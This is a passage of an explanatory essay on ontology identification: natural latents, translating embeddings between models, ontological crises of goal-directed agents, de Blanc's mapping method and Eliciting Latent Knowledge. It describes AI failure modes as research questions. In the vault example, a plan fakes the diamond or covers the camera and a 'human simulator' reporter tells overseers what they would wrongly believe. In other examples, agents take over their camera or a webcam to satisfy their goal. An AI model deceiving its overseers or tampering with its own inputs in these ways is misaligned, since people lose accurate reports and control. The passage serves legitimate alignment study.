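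*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) describes Eisenstat's two requirements for a perfect score. First, you must be able to reconstruct each notebook from the answer to any one of the questions on its tags, as you can tell the season from the weather in any village. Second, any connection between notebooks must go through notebooks with wider tags, as the villages' details are connected only by the season. These are versions of redundancy and mediation for a whole system of concepts. The post also proves that an imperfect score exceeds the least possible one by the sum of two parts, one for each kind of failure.

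Two perfect condensations don't have to match notebook by notebook. One clerk might write 1 in a village's notebook for wind or fog and 0 for sun or rain, while another might write 1 for wind or rain and 0 for sun or fog. Neither digit determines the other on its own, but either digit together with the season does. Eisenstat proves that, in general, a notebook and all those with wider tags together contain the same information as the corresponding set of notebooks in any other perfect condensation.

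Natural latents are a special case with one shared notebook. We put the natural latent in a notebook tagged with every observation, and each observation's remaining details in its own notebook. No notebook has more tags than the shared one, so two perfect condensations of this kind must agree on that notebook by itself. This is the earlier result that two natural latents determine each other.

Perfect condensation is often impossible. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Any two of the three facts (the two switch positions and whether the lamp is on) determine the third, so all three together take only 2 bits. But any two are independent, so a shared notebook could contain nothing that a single answer would reveal. The clerk therefore needs three separate notebooks, which hold 3 bits in total.

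The theory also depends on visitors asking several questions at once. If each asked only one, the full reports in the first row of the table would score perfectly, and nobody would need the concept of a season. *Condensation* admits that this assumption is hard to justify except by its results. It adds that the theory ignores how much computation the clerk has to do, a serious omission in an account of how real minds form concepts.

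*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) discusses less tidy cases. If no two concepts within either system bear on nearly the same observations, the two systems' concepts can correspond one to one. If only one system meets this condition, each of its concepts corresponds to a group of the other's. If neither does, the match may be looser, with a few of one system's concepts together determining each concept of the other. For example, two people could summarize a path that wanders up and down at random by its position at a few moments, then fill in the moments between. If they chose different moments, none of their summaries would match exactly, but a few of one person's would give a good estimate of each of the other's. Eisenstat's main example of a nearly perfect condensation involves sums of dice rolls, and he says that less artificial examples are needed.

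### The same information about different things

Even a perfect match between latents doesn't answer Quine's question about "gavagai". Suppose Alice's model has a variable for whether a rabbit is in view, and Bob's has one for whether an undetached rabbit part is in view. Each variable determines the other, so if one is a natural latent, both are. The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information in Alice's concept, but it doesn't determine what either concept refers to.

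Quine argued that rival theories could match every observation without being reducible to each other term by term. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem answers part of this argument by identifying some terms for which the reduction can't fail, provided both theories have latents that fully explain the observations. Even then, a translator who had matched the right variables would face the same choice as with a proxy function.

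The theorem has similar limits when one theory replaces another. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check that their concepts will survive in later theories. Newtonian mass looks like a good candidate, since different experiments on the same body give nearly the same mass. But at ordinary speeds those experiments fit rest mass and relativistic mass almost equally well. So a later physicist can be sure of finding a match for the old concept, but may find more than one.

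*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) gives a stricter account of translation, in which a word and its translation must be true of the same objects. Translating "red" into Latin as *rubrum* passes this test, while translating it as *unum* ("one") fails. The test would also catch someone who had swapped "yes" and "no", although the swapped variable carries exactly the same information. But it needs a list of objects that both sides accept. If the objects are whole scenes, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are true of the same ones, so the test can't tell them apart. If the list includes rabbits and their parts as separate objects, the test can tell the words apart, but only if the translator already knows which of those objects the speaker's word is true of.

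Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have solved this. They say that agents who want to communicate could use words for natural latents, but would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. The remaining difference is harmless for many purposes, such as predicting where rabbits will be, but it could matter more to an agent whose goal was about rabbits.

### Whether trained networks converge

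Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect real systems to use natural latents, though the theorem doesn't imply that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it for prediction. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, which should make it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

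In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that large neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared networks by which inputs each one represents as similar. Two networks match on this measure if, for example, both place a photograph of a cat close to one of a dog and far from one of a bridge, even if their internal numbers are very different.

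Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, put a stronger version of the idea to the test. They tried to translate one model's text embeddings into another's without ever seeing two embeddings of the same text. Their method, vec2vec, converts embeddings from both models into a common form and back out again. Its training rewards it for meeting four conditions:

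- A second network can't distinguish the translated embeddings from real ones.
- Converting an embedding into the common form and back to its own model recovers the original.
- Translating an embedding into the other model and back also recovers the original.
- Embeddings that were similar before translation remain similar afterwards.

The third condition resembles the there-and-back requirement in definitional equivalence. By itself, it would let a translator swap the embeddings for cats and bridges, as long as the translator swapped them back when translating in the other direction. The last condition rules out most such swaps, because cats and bridges have different neighbours.

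Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model, with no passage in both sets. They tested whether a translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any other in a batch of 8,192. For most pairs of models, the untranslated embeddings almost never matched. After translation, 82% to 100% did, depending on the pair. A few pairs matched almost perfectly without translation, but those models were all built on the same earlier network, BERT, so they are weak evidence of convergence.

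The translators did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. The table shows the results for translating from the model GTR to the model E5. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are in direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical.

| Text | Average cosine similarity to the correct target | Correct target closest |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 0.83 | 84% |
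| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
| Hospital records | 0.82 | 1% |

The similarity score barely changed while the translations went from mostly right to almost always wrong. Hospital records resemble each other, so a translated embedding can probably be close to the correct target but closer to many wrong ones. A high average similarity is therefore poor evidence that a translation has preserved fine distinctions. But this failure doesn't show that the two models represent hospital records incompatibly, because the translator had never trained on them. Other pairs did better on the same records, and one pair built on BERT was right every time.

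*mini-vec2vec* (2025) later simplified the method by using linear transformations, which can rotate and stretch a space but not bend it. *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data* (2025) extended the idea to images, putting them in the same space as text. In one experiment, a converter trained to turn embeddings of face images into pictures also produced meaningful faces from embeddings of written descriptions. This paper's method isn't entirely free of matched examples, since one of its tests used 500 pairs of images and captions.

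*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) may explain why simple translations work. It proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's internal representation is a linear mixture of terms, each reflecting how probable the possible values of an underlying concept are, given the text. If two models mix the same concepts in different proportions, a linear map may be enough to translate one model's representation into the other's. One condition, similar to redundancy, is that the text nearly determines the concepts. But the proof assumes that true underlying concepts generate the text, so it can't be used as evidence that such concepts exist.

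*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that networks are converging but disputes what they are converging on. Huh and colleagues' measure compares only relations between representations, and in their analysis those relations converge on a pattern that reflects how often things occur together in the data. So the measure gives no reason to believe in an ideal reality behind the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, *Reality and Practice* proposes that categories are useful ways of compressing experience. On this reading, the networks are converging on how people currently use words and images, and the shared structure would change if those practices did.

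Networks trained on much the same human writing could agree because the writers did. This is a strong objection to treating their agreement as proof that their categories are the right ones. It is less of a problem for translating between the networks, since translation needs a shared structure, whatever its source. A more informative experiment would train separate networks on the writing of communities that sort the world differently and test which concepts still match.

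## Carrying a goal into a new world-model

If an agent matches a concept in its old world-model to the wrong concept in its new one, it may start pursuing a different goal. The standard example is the diamond maximizer, an imaginary AI that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started, uses diamond because the amount of it seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

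A utility function assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is by an agent's goal. Suppose the agent's world-model is a list of atoms, in which every carbon atom has the label 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function can then count the 6s that have exactly four other 6s on their lists. Later the agent learns quantum physics and adopts a model whose basic elements are fields. The new model contains no 6s, so the utility function has nothing to count. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its new world-model lacks the terms that define its goal.

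Most people would say that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, and that the agent should now count such nuclei. Arbital calls this kind of adjustment utility rebinding, and states that it has no formula that would make an agent do it.

Without one, the agent could behave very strangely. Arbital describes an agent that can only consider worlds made of old-fashioned atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the output to its camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. It would no longer value any diamond its designers could show it, even though its goal is still exactly what they wrote.

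A world-model can also change for more ordinary reasons. A practical agent would represent an aeroplane by its wings and engines, not atom by atom, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics. If it learned its model from data, its designers may not know how it represents diamonds in the first place. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, in an AI's learned world-model, the things that a goal or question was about.

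A commenter on the article objected that the difficulty comes from the toy example, which encourages people to write out a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. An agent that had learned what a word refers to could presumably keep learning as its physics improved. This is a fair criticism of the list of 6s, but the designers would still need some assurance that the agent had learned about diamonds and not about something that had so far occurred alongside them.

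### Goals about what the agent sees

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's sensory input. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the set of possible inputs stays the same however the agent's picture of the world changes. For example, a camera with a million pixels has the same set of possible images under any theory of physics.

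Defining the goal in terms of the signals an agent receives changes the goal. An agent that wants its camera to show diamonds can take control of the camera and feed it pictures of diamonds. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for that.

A similar problem arises when an AI tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds. *The Pointers Problem* gives an example in which one world contains a genocide in a country that the pictures barely cover. From the pictures, a person would probably rank that world equal to a similar one without the genocide, even though they would much prefer the second. People mostly care about latent variables, the things they infer from what they see.

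*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) therefore proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. The designers can't see the model in advance, so they have to specify what to look for in it. This approach makes the goal about the world again, but it brings back the risk of a crisis, because the specification has to pick out the right thing every time the model changes.

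Arbital sketches such a specification for carbon. The agent would look for things made of six smaller things of one sort, near six of a second sort and six of a third, and bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. It could repeat this search after every update to its world-model. Read literally, the specification matches only atoms with six neutrons, so the search would miss carbon-13, which has seven and makes up about 1% of natural carbon.

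### A map from the new model to the old one

De Blanc's method does not require a description of the valued thing. The agent looks for a map φ from each state of the new model O₁ to a probability distribution over states of the old model O₀. If U is the utility function on the old states, the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to, which de Blanc writes as U∘φ.

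The method applies to models with a finite number of states. Each model has a table T for every action, giving the chances of moving from one state to another, and a table A giving the chances of each sensory input in each state. De Blanc chooses φ together with a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other as well as possible:

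- To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can translate the state into the old model, predict there and translate the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁, and φT₁φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀.
- Both models should predict similar sensory input. So A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program that started from random maps and improved them step by step found this φ, the best result of ten runs:

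| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end squares in the old and new models match, as do the squares next to them, and the new middle square counts as about half of each old middle square.

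The simulation gives the correct result when the agent moves right from new square 4. The map turns new square 4 into old square 3, moving right leads to old square 4, and φ⁻¹ turns that into new square 5. The simulation does much worse from new square 3. The agent might be on old square 2 or old square 3, so after moving right it is on old square 3 with probability 0.503 or old square 4 with probability 0.496. The correct result is new square 4, but φ⁻¹ gives new square 4 only 0.715 of the weight of old square 3 and none of the weight of old square 4. The simulation is therefore right with probability 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36.

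De Blanc scores each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. When only one result is possible, as here, this is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to that result. The divergence is zero for the first prediction and about 1.5 bits for the second. Some divergence is unavoidable because four states can't represent five distinct ones, and the program looks for the maps with the lowest total.

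The agent can now carry over its goal. Each row below shows the new utilities for a goal that assigned 1 to the named squares of the old corridor and 0 to the other squares.

| Goal in the old model | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand away from both ends | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
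| Stand on the third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's own example, the goal of standing at the right end, carries over perfectly. So does the goal of standing away from both ends, apart from rounding. But an agent whose goal was to stand on the third square would walk to the fourth.

That might be what its designers wanted. The old third square was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in the longer corridor those are different places. The fourth square is correct if the designers chose the old square because of a socket beside the right-hand door, while the third is correct if they measured from the left. Neither model contains the reason for the choice, so comparing the models can't reveal it. The right end is easy to carry over as a goal because the agent can see when it is there, whichever model it uses.

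De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. This is sensible, since labels are arbitrary, but it means the method can swap states that play the same role. Suppose a button sends the agent at random to one of two rooms that look alike. If the goal was to be in a particular room, the map could attach the goal to the other one, much as a proxy function can reassign names without changing any truth value.

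The match is also looser than formal equivalence. An old state translated into the new model and back returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but for the new middle square, translated into the old model and back, the probability is only 0.276. De Blanc calls both results close to the original, which seems generous for that square.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and published it to encourage work on better methods. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same, so a robot that got a new camera along with a new model of physics would need a different method.

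### The diamond in the vault

De Blanc's agent can inspect both of its models. But when an AI has learned its model from data, people have to find out what the model represents, and the obvious way is to train the AI to answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why that might fail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that runs the locks and other machinery of a vault containing a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show under a given plan. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted video people like best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video. People would like to ask it whether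 the diamond is still there.

To make this possible, they add a reporter, an additional network component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A direct translator looks for the diamond in the predictor's representation. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator can check those points for a diamond. A human simulator instead takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

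| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| Someone replaces it with a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first two, so the honest reporter and the human simulator get the same score. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

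Harder training cases would help, but perhaps not enough. A person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video truthfully. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who considers every trick a person could think of. AI assistants might teach people more, but then a reporter could imitate the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues also consider having people adopt whatever world-model predicts best. That model might not contain diamonds, in which case people using it could label what the video shows but not whether the diamond is in the vault.

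Another approach is to penalize the human simulator for how it works. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model is fixed, while the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's model moves further from ours. A penalty for complexity could therefore end up favouring the simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought limiting computation was more promising, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They still found ways it could fail, and left it for further research.

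These failures are all worst cases. Christiano and colleagues count a method as a failure once they can describe one plausible predictor for which it goes wrong, so their report doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### What was known by 2026

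Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn part of the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. They prove that in suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem enough to produce honesty.

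Their example of what can go wrong is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. If the engineer is right about every training example, "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call this code correct?" have the same answers throughout training. The answers differ later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases:

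- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible will imitate the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an imitator.

The second result follows almost directly from the indifference it assumes. If two agents do equally well and the training method doesn't distinguish between them, it may produce the wrong one. Real training methods probably aren't indifferent, because they find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem doesn't establish which ones. It also doesn't rule out methods that inspect the agent's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, but they don't offer a solution.

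*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence what a language model learns from imperfect supervision by training it under many levels of supervision, from poor to good, and including the level in its input. Users then ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will continue the trend towards the truth. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model might instead give the answer that would satisfy a very careful person, who could still miss the fake diamond.

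None of these theorems covers ontology identification, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables. They ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that doesn't map to anything in its world-model. So by 2026 eliciting knowledge was still unsolved for agents that share our categories, and researchers had not agreed on how to state the problem for agents that don't.

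### When a valued term splits

Even if an agent could list everything in its new model that an old word might have meant, it would still have to decide which of these things to value. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes discussions of the subject because they tend to use examples in which the right answer is fairly obvious, such as the discovery that carbon atoms have nuclei.

Carrying a goal into a new model can change what an agent chooses, even when the old and new models are equivalent. In a world of n individuals, Carnap counts n objects, while the Polish logician, who also counts sums of individuals, counts 2ⁿ − 1. An agent that wants as many objects as possible might have to choose between four individuals for certain and a coin toss between five and two. If it counts as Carnap does, it will choose the four, because the toss averages 3.5 objects, but if it counts as the Polish logician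 does, it will choose the toss, which averages 17 objects against 15 for the certain option.

If the agent counts objects the way Carnap does, the sure option gives four objects and the coin toss gives an average of 3.5, so it takes the sure option. If it counts the way the Polish logician does, the sure option gives 15 objects and the coin toss gives either 31 or 3, an average of 17, so it takes the coin toss. An agent that changed its way of counting but kept its goal attached to the word "object" would therefore switch to the coin toss, though it had learned nothing new about the world.

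The equivalence offers a remedy by translating Carnap's "object" as "object with no smaller parts". An agent that used this translation would choose as before. But the translation only preserves the old goal. If the designers had never thought about sums, they can't use it to work out which of the two goals they would have preferred.

The new model often also has distinctions that the old one lacked. For example, a Newtonian engineer might build an agent to gather as much mass as possible. When the agent discovers relativity, it has to choose whether to maximize rest mass or relativistic mass.

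| Plan | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect another 100 grams | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Accelerate the kilogram to 0.6 of the speed of light | 1 kg | 1.25 kg | 1.125 kg |

The best plan depends on which quantity the goal refers to. If Field is right that the Newtonian word "mass" partially referred to both, the old goal doesn't rank the plans. The engineer probably wanted more iron, not faster iron, but that is a fact about the engineer and doesn't follow from either theory of physics.

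Arbital makes the same point about carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A diamond maximizer that discovers neutrons has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. It presumably counts if the diamond is for cutting glass, but someone who wanted it for a ring might disagree, because carbon-14 is radioactive.

Chimpanzees are a more serious case. People who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds depend on many separate abilities, and that chimpanzees have some of them. We could know every relevant fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee. A programmer who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would be deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, perhaps without noticing. I think this is the strongest reason to doubt that ontology identification could ever be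 purely technical.

### When a valued term has no successor

Some goals contain terms that correspond to nothing in the new world-model. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls such goals warrantless. One of his examples is an agent from the Middle Ages that kills witches to eradicate disease. Another is an agent told to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

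The two examples call for different responses. The witch-hunter's designers wanted less disease, so the agent could stop hunting witches and fight bacteria instead. It would be returning to the purpose behind the goal, not translating "witch" as "bacterium", since nothing true of witches is true of bacteria. The search for the sister has no such purpose behind it, unless the person mainly wanted company, so the agent should probably stop and report what it has found.

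Other cases lie in between. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should arguably say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was absent. Kitcher treats "dephlogisticated air" in much the same way.

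Pärnpuu concludes that ontology identification is a family of problems. The easiest have a bridge law, a rule connecting a term in one theory to a term in another, as physicists connect heat to the motion of molecules. Pain is harder, because different brains may produce it in different ways, and incommensurable theories are harder still. This seems right, and it suggests that a method's success with heat is weak evidence that it would work for pain.

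### Choosing among the candidates

De Blanc proposes choosing the candidate that best fits the old model's structure. This needs no human help, and it works when one candidate fits much better than the others. But rest mass and relativistic mass fit the old model almost equally well at the speeds Newtonians knew about, so a tiny difference in fit could decide what the agent does with all its iron.

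A second response is to prefer natural concepts. The hope, described on Arbital, is that an agent with the right kind of world-model would already have a category for diamond, which its designers could then find. Natural latents would make this more likely, since they are the concepts that different models are most likely to share. But a natural category isn't always the one people value. Chemists group carbon-14 with ordinary carbon, but the person with the ring has a good reason to distinguish them.

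The agent could also spread its value over the candidates, as φ does with the new middle square. This favours whichever candidate the agent can increase most easily, even though it looks cautious. At 0.99 of the speed of light, a kilogram of iron has a relativistic mass of about 7.1 kilograms. Averaging that with its rest mass gives just over 4, so the agent would rather accelerate its kilogram than collect another three. Even if relativistic mass counted for only a tenth of the average, the agent would still rather accelerate its kilogram than collect another half a kilogram.

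Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead, especially when the candidates lead to different plans. But the agent has to find the programmers in its new model too. If it thinks of them as made of carbon atoms and now finds only fields, the problem recurs. Defining them by what appears on a certain webcam would let it manipulate the webcam. The commenter who objected to the toy example thought that an agent could relearn what "programmer" refers to the way it first learned it. That is plausible for people, who are easy to recognize in most models, but it depends on the agent having learned the word correctly the first time.

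A more basic difficulty is that people may not know the answer, or may give one based on a misleading video. Christiano and colleagues try to limit how much anyone has to ask. They think it might be enough for an AI to keep people safe, leave their options open and let them work out what they value over time. The AI would then need to answer only clear questions, such as whether someone is alive and well. They argue that if the answer to such a question is ever borderline, something has already gone wrong.

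They also suggest asking why a thing looks as it does. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06 with parts chosen to look the same. People may disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it is plainly false that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. An AI that thinks in terms of fields should be able to tell them so. Asking why the chair looks the same avoids having to decide whether it is the same chair, and the same kind of question would also expose a fake diamond. It doesn't help with chimpanzees, since nobody is unsure where chimpanzees come from.

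### The same crisis in people

Dai (2012) observes in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that people are in much the same position as these agents. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house, until a prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with particle physics. The robot's utility function refers to coins, which the new model doesn't represent, so the robot crashes.

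Crashing is one of the safer outcomes. According to Pärnpuu, Stuart Armstrong ranked a crisis that added a lot of noise to an AI's goal as the most dangerous, because people would find the change hard to detect.

According to Dai, people don't break down when they learn physics because they never really switch models. They still divide the world into themselves, other people and mere matter, and use physics when they need a better prediction, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. One commenter on Dai's post saw no crisis, since learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them any harder to eat. Another asked at what point a fetus can feel pain and whether animals can, questions the everyday model doesn't settle.

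An AI could copy this strategy by keeping its old model and valuing outcomes according to how that model would represent them. A third commenter proposed something similar, treating the way the world produces our everyday picture as part of what we value. This is U∘φ again, with ordinary perception as the map. It has the same weakness as the human simulator, because an agent that valued what the old picture showed would be satisfied with a fake that produced the same picture. People avoid this partly by caring whether their picture is accurate.

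Dai doubts that the human strategy will last. It may fail if people can copy or merge their minds, since the category of oneself would then split much as mass did. Dai also raises the possibility that no translation of our values into physics is principled enough to satisfy us, because evolution put our everyday model together piecemeal. A commenter replied that the requirements instead leave too many acceptable translations. The examples of the corridor and the two kinds of mass support the commenter, since in each case the old goal allowed more than one reading. People can still choose among such readings, but they can't expect a better theory of physics to determine which one to choose.
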